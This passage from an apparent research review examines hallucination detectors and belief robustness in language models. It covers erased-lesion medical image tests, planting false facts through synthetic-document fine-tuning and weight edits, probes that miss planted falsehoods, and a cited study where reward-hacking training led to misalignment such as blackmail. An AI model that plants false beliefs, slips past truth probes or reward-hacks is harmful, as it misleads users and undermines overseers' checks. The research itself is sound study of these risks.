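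These models would have passed a test that used blank pictures. A blank picture removes the lesion but also everything that makes a lesion likely, such as the surrounding tissue or a surgical instrument in view. Erasing only the lesion leaves those cues in place, which makes the test harder. It also makes the test more realistic, since a doctor's pictures of healthy tissue contain those cues too. Part of the problem is not specific to erased lesions, because the models also reported findings in 9% to 31% of unedited pictures without a lesion.

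To allow for the control edit, the researchers subtracted how often a model denied the finding, or referred the case to a doctor, when the lesion was still there:

$$\mathrm{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that denies the finding whenever it detects an edit. A perfect model scores 1. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

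The erasures were not always complete. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of them without knowing which pictures had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Leftover traces therefore don't explain the whole effect, though 20 is a small sample and more radiologists are still reviewing pictures. Vague questions also contributed. When a polyp had been erased, the models reported a finding 27% of the time when asked about a polyp and 52% when asked about any abnormality, which could include something else in the picture.

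Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on pictures edited in the same way. It reported only 10% of the erased lesions and scored 0.76, while still detecting 85% of the real ones. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy video frames, each with one frame showing a polyp and one without, it scored only 0.24, the same as before the training. Training can therefore improve a model's responses to pictures with the evidence edited out without making it any better at detecting the absence of evidence in unedited ones.

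## Planted and unfamiliar facts under challenge

Researchers can give a model evidence for something false, rather than taking evidence away, and see how firmly it sticks to the falsehood. This tells them where the error came from, whereas they can only guess at the source of confident errors that occur naturally.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They chose facts of four kinds, which differ in how plausible a model finds them beforehand:

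- **Egregious:** gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).
- **Subtle:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Before the cutoff** (the date when the model's training data end): the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- **After the cutoff:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

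For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting background and consequences.

### Three ways to plant a falsehood

The simplest method is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

They also edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit, a method that changes what the model associates with a subject. For example, it can make "the optimal temperature for cake baking" lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles only short associations, so they broke each description into single-sentence claims and edited those.

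The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented documents that treat the falsehood as true. For each falsehood, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total), including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to bring up the falsehood in unrelated conversations.

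### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how closely a planted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measured it in three ways.

One test was whether the model used the planted fact when nobody had mentioned it. After planting the cake temperature, the researchers asked for smart-oven software, safety procedures for commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which is relevant because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the planted fact or the real one better. Prompting and synthetic documents usually passed this test, while direct edits mostly failed. The edited models often picked up one piece of the planted story without the rest.

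Prompting did much worse than training on documents when the researchers challenged the planted fact. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents generally kept it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented documents.

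One planted fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had actually rejected it. When told to doubt its training, the prompted model gave the real result. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%.

More reasoning made little difference. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces, and some of those switches were from the true version to the false one.

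The last measure compared the model's hidden states for planted facts with those for genuine knowledge. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the researchers had planted the claim through prompting or documents. The probe therefore did not detect the difference between the two methods that appeared under challenge.

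A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The planted true facts were meant to stop the probes from simply detecting signs of synthetic training. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it. Even when a probe catches a claim, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. One probe partly relied on features for "normal" as opposed to surprising content, probably because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often.

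### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

Egregious facts were the exception on all three measures. A model trained on documents that described gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. This fact had as many training documents as the others, so the amount of training in its favour can't explain the weakness. The model had also learned much physics that contradicts the inverse-cube law.

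A falsehood was easier to plant if the model already gave it a fairly high probability. Before planting anything, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures.

When challenged, a model may drop a planted fact because little supports it, or because a lot supports it but even more contradicts it. The challenge alone doesn't show which reason applies.

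### Belief or role-play

A model might also keep asserting a falsehood because training taught it to play a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern about training on synthetic documents, and adds that a planted belief may hold in some contexts but not in others.

Slocum and colleagues checked for simple pretence by instructing an unmodified model to act as if the false fact were true. The model did well on direct questions, but much worse when it was also told to scrutinise its answers. When they described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, it dropped subtle falsehoods and falsehoods set before its knowledge cutoff far more often than the models trained on documents did. This makes it unlikely that the trained models were pretending in the same way, although a role learned from 40,000 documents could be harder to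 drop than one assigned in a prompt.

### Support in training, whether or not it is good evidence

Since these facts were false by design, resistance to challenge can't be a reliable sign of truth. But training supported them, as it does stable misconceptions, so the results don't count against the fragility hypothesis. The results suggest that resistance tracks how well training supports a claim.

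Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents supporting a planted fact, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. With the total fixed at 40,000, models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about distant consequences. For one egregious falsehood, 80% of answers followed it after training on the full set, compared with 50% when 2,000 documents were repeated for the same number of training steps.

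The apparent quality of the evidence mattered little. Attributing claims to real institutions, fictional ones or none made no clear difference. The researchers also labelled every document at the top as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The label weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily tell that the documents were false when asked. "Support" here therefore means something closer to consistent repetition than to good reasons.

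Repeating a falsehood in training wasn't always enough to make the model keep following it. When the training texts were conversations with instructions to pretend, the model stopped following the falsehood once the instructions were removed. The researchers think the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

Most of these comparisons measured whether a model would state the planted fact or choose it over the real one. They did not measure how many documents are needed for a model to maintain the fact through a debate, so the link between how much support a fact has and how well it resists challenge is partly an inference.

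A simulated web search provides the closest comparison between planted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. When the search returned a detailed account of the real facts, models trained on falsehoods often abandoned those falsehoods. But when it returned the false account, the unmodified model often abandoned what it had correctly learned. The two effects were of similar size for most kinds of fact. Using contrary search results to expose planted falsehoods would therefore also make models abandon a lot of genuine knowledge.

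### Acting on a fact without holding to it

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, separated two kinds of support by training Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. The training documents covered many false facts, and each document was preceded by the fact it was about. The model was then tested on facts that were not in the training data. Before this training, it acted on the marked fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

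On questions about consequences and rough estimates, this model performed nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except for events after the cutoff. But it abandoned the facts more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. This fits the idea that resistance depends on training support, since the model was trained on no documents about those facts.

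Separate training also made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts and invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Some of their firmness may come from this more general damage, which complicates the comparison.

A planted belief that passes tests of belief depth may not have the effects of a real one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to get a high score) is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view even under adversarial prompting and in debate. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack, training that can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by resorting to blackmail.

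Learning to reward hack should have done less damage to a model that believed hacking was acceptable. Instead, the model's misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Stating in the prompt during training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the damage. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can form new associations but does not easily override existing ones. Their planted belief was a value judgement, so the result may not apply to facts about cake temperatures or golfers. Still, a claim in a prompt, which is usually easy to dislodge, shaped later learning as intended, while the more resistant planted belief did not.

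### Familiar fiction and invented names

Planting a fact makes it both more familiar and better supported. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tried to study familiarity separately from truth in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is familiar from a cartoon. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" contains only invented names, so a model has probably never seen anything like it.

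They tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Each model first judged true statements, such as that Surat is in India, by choosing between "true", "false" and "neither". The researchers then put 100 fictional or invented statements before the question, as a context of accepted beliefs, and asked again. If $B_0$ is the set of true statements that the model first accepted and $B_\Theta$ the set it accepts with the added context, the retraction rate is

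$$\rho = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B_\Theta|}{|B_0|}.$$

A model that first accepts 80 true statements and then rejects 40 of those has a retraction rate of 0.5.

| Median retraction rate | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statements, spelled like real-world ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented statements, spelled like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional statements | 0.27 | 0.34 |
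| Fictional statements that are true in their story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar statements disrupted the models' judgements more than familiar fiction did, although the pattern was weaker for medical treatments. Odd spelling is unlikely to fully explain this pattern, because the researchers matched the letter patterns of the invented names to those of real or fictional ones.

Familiarity here means how much related text a model has probably read. The researchers could only estimate this, using the probabilities that the models gave to the words in each statement. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false, fictional and then invented ones. So a model can be more familiar with a false statement than with a fictional one that is "true" in its own story.

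The experiment varied the familiarity of the disturbing statements, not of the statements under test, which were all true. The retraction rates therefore don't show that models are less likely to retract familiar facts. An exploratory analysis addresses that question more directly. Rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard", were a recurring theme among the retracted statements in 15 of the 21 models. Ambiguous names, such as Lima for the city in Ohio, were another in 10 models. But a language model proposed these themes after looking at examples, and the researchers did not measure how much more often models retracted obscure facts.

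The scoring may also be misleading because it counts a switch to "neither" as a retraction, just like a switch to "false". A hundred lines of meaningless names might make "neither" seem the expected answer, regardless of what the model has learned about Surat.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which they relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe. Retraction rates stayed below 0.08 in every domain. Only the probe's labels change in this test, so the model itself is not perturbed. The low rates show that the hidden states for true statements remain easy to pick out, but they are little evidence of whether the model would keep its answers under pressure.

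### Knowing the surrounding facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose that a correct answer is more robust when the model also knows related facts. They started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it stopped doing so when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

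To predict which answers would survive, they devised a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief. Let $p^*$ be the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ the shares for $m$ questions about related facts. The score is

$$S = p^* \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

The second factor is the geometric mean of the model's accuracy on the related questions. Suppose a model always gets the main question right, and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time. Then its score is $S = 1 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. If it always got even one related question wrong, its score would be 0.

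The researchers built a set of 2,000 questions with about eight related facts each. They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly every time, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The interference came either from other speakers or from sources such as blogs, news reports and academic papers. Some of it stated a wrong answer, while some only gave true but irrelevant facts about a plausible wrong candidate, such as Leibniz when the answer was Newton.

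| Accuracy under interference | Other speakers, low scores | Other speakers, high scores | Sources, low scores | Sources, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

High-scoring answers survived more often than low-scoring ones in every comparison, typically by about 10 percentage points. The gap widened as the pressure grew. When every other speaker gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on high-scoring questions and from 97% to 62% on low-scoring ones. Accuracy was considerably higher in both groups when a single speaker gave the right answer.

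The score is a weak guide to individual answers, however, because most low-scoring answers also survived. Predicting that Qwen3-30B's low-scoring answers would change under pressure from other speakers, and that its high-scoring ones would not, would give an AUROC of about 0.58 by our calculation. The difference was much larger between the top and bottom 5% (87.7% and 49.0%), but those groups contained only 36 questions each.

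A model may also change an answer that had support. Asking Qwen3-30B to reconsider raised its accuracy on low-scoring questions under pressure from other speakers from 70.8% to 83.5%, so many of the wrong answers were apparently temporary concessions to the context.

Computing the score requires the correct answers to the main question and all the related ones. This limits its use on new questions, where a tester is usually trying to find out whether the answer is right. The score also leaves out stable errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has $p^* = 0$ and scores 0. The score compares correct answers with each other, as Shi and colleagues did with hidden states under rewording. A version for planted falsehoods could mark answers against the fictional world that Slocum and colleagues described, which would test whether a false but well-connected belief resists pressure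 as well as a true one.

### Training the resistance directly

Xu and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 true facts it had originally got wrong. After training on varied wordings of each question and answer, it answered 92.4% correctly, but only 30.9% under interference. They then trained it further to give the same answer with or without preceding text, some of it about related facts and some of it general background. Accuracy under interference rose to 60.6%, while accuracy without it hardly changed, at 93.0%.

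The facts were equally true in both cases, and the model recalled them about equally well without interference, but its resistance depended on how it had learned them. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents plant deeper beliefs than paraphrases do, but it weakens the claim that resistance measures how well a fact is supported. The additional training rewarded the model for ignoring context, and general background text provides no evidence for a particular fact. A model could learn to resist challenges to an answer this way without gaining better grounds for it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the same ability could be used to protect incorrect information from correction.

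## How well fragility scores work as detectors

To use any of these disturbances as a detector, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. A threshold that works on one subject can fail on another if scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose correct arithmetic answers score about 2 and wrong ones about 3, while correct history answers score about 7 and wrong ones about 8. A threshold of 2.5 separates right from wrong in arithmetic but flags every history answer.

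### Scores that shift with the subject

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in three scores computed from the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers wrote questions with numerical answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list. They fed the model each question with a correct or incorrect answer. The hidden score measures how spread out the tokens' hidden states are, matrix entropy measures the spread in another way, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. All three come from a single pass, without any perturbation.

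| AUROC on the largest errors | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The figures in the last column are about what we would expect if scores varied far more between subjects than within them. If each subject had the same number of answers, two thirds of the pairs of an error and a correct answer would come from different subjects, and the detector would do no better than guessing on those pairs. The hidden score averages 0.71 within subjects, so its overall AUROC would be (0.71 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.57.

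The proposed fix is a perturbation. Yeats and colleagues changed the number in each answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and computed the score $f$ for all six altered answers. If these have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the normalised score of the original answer is

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a correct history answer scores 7 and its altered versions average 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $f^* = (7 - 8)/0.5 = -2$. A correct arithmetic answer that scores 2, with altered versions averaging 3 and the same standard deviation, also gets −2. A wrong answer whose score equals the average of its altered versions gets 0 in either subject, so one threshold can work for both subjects.

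Normalising raised the hidden score's AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 on all three subjects together. The score had reached only 0.88 on multiplication alone, so normalising must do more than cancel differences between subjects. It compares each answer with close alternative answers to the same question, which may be an easier task. When an answer is off by only 1 or 2, one of the altered versions is the correct answer. In slides on the same work, Yeats and colleagues alter the wrong answer "11" to "What is 4 x 3?", and one of the altered answers is 12.

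The test also used errors that the researchers had written, not errors the model made. When a model generates its own answer, it usually gives a number to which it assigns a higher probability than the neighbouring ones. A confident wrong date might therefore be more probable than its altered versions, just as a correct date is. The method also needs suitable alternatives, which are simple to produce for numbers but less so for names or explanations.

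Error rates also vary by subject, which affects how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong. *HalluScan* (2026) reports error rates of 2.5% on common-sense questions and 93% on scientific ones. Suppose a detector catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers in both subjects. By our calculation, 99% of the flagged scientific answers would be wrong, but only 13% of the flagged common-sense answers would be. *HalluScan* also sorted 600 responses into eight groups by how consistent they were under resampling. In the least consistent group, 73% of responses were wrong, but even in the most consistent group, 36% were wrong.

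### What a single pass can detect

A perturbation test takes more computation than a probe that reads the hidden states once, so it should perform better to justify its use. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested how simple such a probe can be. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, and they penalized large weights to limit overfitting. Its AUROC averaged 0.952 over three models and three datasets, and none of twelve more complex designs improved on it. Methods that needed no training, such as token probabilities or asking the model whether the answer was true, scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

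Most of the signal lay along a single direction. If $\mu_1$ is the average hidden state for hallucinated answers and $\mu_0$ the average for factual ones, the direction is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

Measuring only how far each answer lay along $\delta$ gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing $\delta$ from the hidden states reduced the AUROC to 0.499, no better than guessing.

These scores aren't comparable with those of most fragility detectors, because the datasets, not the model, supplied the true and false answers. In a small trial on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers to TruthfulQA, but the direction learned from those answers scored only 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. A probe trained on the model's own answers might find a different direction that works, but the 0.952 doesn't show how well a probe would monitor a model in use.

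Probes also transfer poorly between datasets. The directions that Lee and colleagues found on different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) likewise reports that probes trained on one dataset did little better than guessing on others. Training on several datasets together brought AUROCs back to between 0.73 and 0.91.

Studies that compared fragility scores with probes on the same answers give mixed results. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed much better than a probe, while in *The Confidence Manifold* the two tied on standard questions and probes were far better on misconceptions. The result on misconceptions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a probe still detects many of the errors a model repeats. Luo and colleagues' method beat a linear probe, but its advantage shrank as the number of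 labelled answers grew. Perturbation seems to add most when there are too few labelled examples from the right subject to train a probe.

A probe doesn't necessarily detect falsehood either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides hallucinations into those with no support in what the model has learned and those that come from misleading associations. The unsupported ones had distinctive hidden states, but the hidden states of the others largely overlapped with those of correct answers, because the model was recalling something in both cases. Hidden states are therefore perhaps a better guide to grounding than to truth, since a misleading association is still something the model learned.

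### When only the answers are available

Companies that keep a model's hidden states private sometimes reveal the probabilities of the tokens in its answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, researchers at the bank BNY compared detectors based on token probabilities with detectors based on meaning. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, on up to seven sets of questions, usually with ten answers per question.

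The ten answers often fell into a single group, which makes semantic entropy zero. When a model was wrong, this happened 39% of the time on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% of the time on a set of financial texts to summarise.

Even within the 99%, the model's ten answers could differ from one another. Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers that entail each other, but this study converted each answer to a vector and grouped those with a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.90 for the summaries). Two summaries that differ in one figure can easily pass that threshold. A graded version of the entropy, computed from the similarities without grouping, reached an AUROC of 0.750 on GPT-5.4's summaries, compared with 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy. The grouping had therefore discarded useful variation.

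The researchers' own token-based score, TopK, uses the same sampled answers:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell_1, \dots, \bar\ell_N)$$

Here $H_i$ is the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token of answer $i$, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose. For GPT-5.4, the company's interface returned only one candidate per token, so every $H_i$ was zero and the score measured only how much the model's confidence varied between answers.

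| AUROC for GPT-5.4 | Semantic entropy | Graded entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

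TopK did at least slightly better than semantic entropy on every dataset, so a model's confidence can be unstable even when the meaning of its answers hardly changes. But TopK missed many errors. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers that formed a single group had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer. No method was best on every dataset, and the best method's confidence interval always overlapped with that of at least one other method.

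A classifier trained on both kinds of signal was the most dependable detector, with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best in 20 of 26 comparisons. However, it needs labelled answers from the same kind of task, and the researchers did not test whether it transfers to other kinds.

Fine-tuning can also change how well these detectors work. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on the same kinds of questions they later tested. The models' accuracy on SQuAD rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, but for one model the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check, rose by 14 points. Better detection went along with less variation in answer length. Some of the earlier variation may have come from the format of the answers rather than from whether the model knew them. Worked examples in the prompt made the answers shorter, but did not make their lengths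 less varied or improve detection.

### False alarms on correct answers

A true fact may also be fragile if the model saw it only once or twice in training. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* raises this problem for its own gradient-based detector. Models often learn rare facts by rote, and the paper expects such facts to sit in sharp minima, as stubborn errors do, so the detector may flag them. The paper argues that this caution is desirable when mistakes have serious consequences, because the model's knowledge of such facts is brittle.

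The reply is somewhat persuasive for a doctor or lawyer who can look up every flagged answer. But people often ask a model about obscure subjects because they can't easily check the answer, and a detector that flags most answers about those subjects is little help to them. A fragility score may also fail to distinguish a rare fact from a correct guess. If a model names an obscure composer's birthplace because one reliable document gave it, the answer is grounded, even if a perturbation easily changes it.

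The paper doesn't measure how many rare facts the detector flags. PopQA would suit such a test, since its questions cover both famous and obscure people and works. The test could compare how often the detector flags correct answers about obscure subjects with how often it flags other correct answers.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) offers indirect evidence that fragility scores work less well as detectors when a model's knowledge is weak. Its method perturbs a question, removes an influential keyword, perturbs the question again, and trains a classifier on the model's responses. When the model has the relevant knowledge, removing a misleading keyword can shift it towards the right answer, which gives the classifier useful information. When that knowledge is weak or missing, correct and wrong answers change in more similar ways.

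Correct answers with low certainty also make it harder to choose a threshold. Simhi and colleagues point out that using the natural proportions of right and wrong answers to set it would be more realistic, but could favour a threshold that misses errors, because errors are relatively rare.

### Cost and access

Semantic entropy requires only text, but it needs several full answers to each question and a further step to group them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, ten answers gave the best average result on text, though the best number varied between datasets. Token-based scores can reuse these answers if the model's provider reveals the token probabilities. On the finance and law questions, using three candidates per token instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

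Like adding noise to activations, the gradient-based detector requires open weights. It takes two forward passes and two backward passes (a calculation normally done only in training), but it doesn't generate extra answers. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, it took 263 seconds, while two rival detectors based on hidden states took over 2,800. With Llama-3-8B, it took 274 seconds, compared with 113 for a simple entropy score.

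Probes also need open weights, and usually labelled answers, but they add almost no computation. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports under 0.1% extra computation for its probe, which can give a warning before the model has finished answering. *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines hidden states with output probabilities and reports results competitive with methods that use only the model's answers, with over 90% less computation. A probe is the obvious place to start for someone who runs an open model on one known task, while resampling makes more sense for a closed model or a task with no labelled examples.

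### Labels that favour some detectors

Most of these comparisons depend on automatic labels. A program labels each of the model's answers as a hallucination or not by comparing it with a short reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) checked several such programs against human labels for 900 answers, of which people judged 499 correct and 401 wrong.

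- **Word overlap:** with a threshold chosen on separate answers, a common measure called ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 errors.
- **Strict entailment:** a model that required the reference to support everything in the answer labelled 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations.
- **A language model as judge:** GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 correct answers when the prompt asked whether the reference supported them. With a prompt that asked about factual errors, it wrongly flagged 76.

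The strict rules penalise extra information. If the reference contains only "Paris" and the model adds a true remark about the Seine, nothing in the reference supports the remark. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such additions from the answers, the strict judge flagged 23% of the correct ones, down from 53%.

Bad labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.80, and a quarter of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct. If the detector scores these like other correct answers, its measured AUROC is $0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.725$. But suppose the mislabelled answers are long, and the detector ranks them above other correct answers 90% of the time because it tends to give long answers high scores. Then its measured AUROC is 0.825.

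*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) suggests that detectors' reported performance is often inflated. It found that labels based on word overlap systematically overstated how well detectors worked. Every method's performance dropped steeply when a language-model judge, validated against human judgments, replaced those labels. Answer length alone could perform as well as some complex detectors, which is a particular concern for fragility scores because a longer answer gives a disturbance more words to change.

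### Long answers, reasoning and newer models

Researchers have tested these detectors mostly on short factual questions and on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The gradient-based detector works on a single key name or term, so its developers don't expect it to suit code, creative writing or abstract reasoning, where an error can run through a whole argument. Probes that don't perturb the model have been tested somewhat more broadly. In their slides, Yeats and colleagues report probes that detect wrong values in tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software), with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.92 on 15 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

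*From Tokens to Semantics* is unusual in testing GPT-5.4 and long documents together, but its long-document set has only 30 items. Each item contains five questions about a regulation or a company filing, and the document doesn't answer the fifth. This tests confabulation well because the correct response to that question is "Not provided in context". But five-fold testing leaves six items per fold, so the AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 are very uncertain. The score also covers all five answers at once, so the user can't tell from a high score which answer the model made up.
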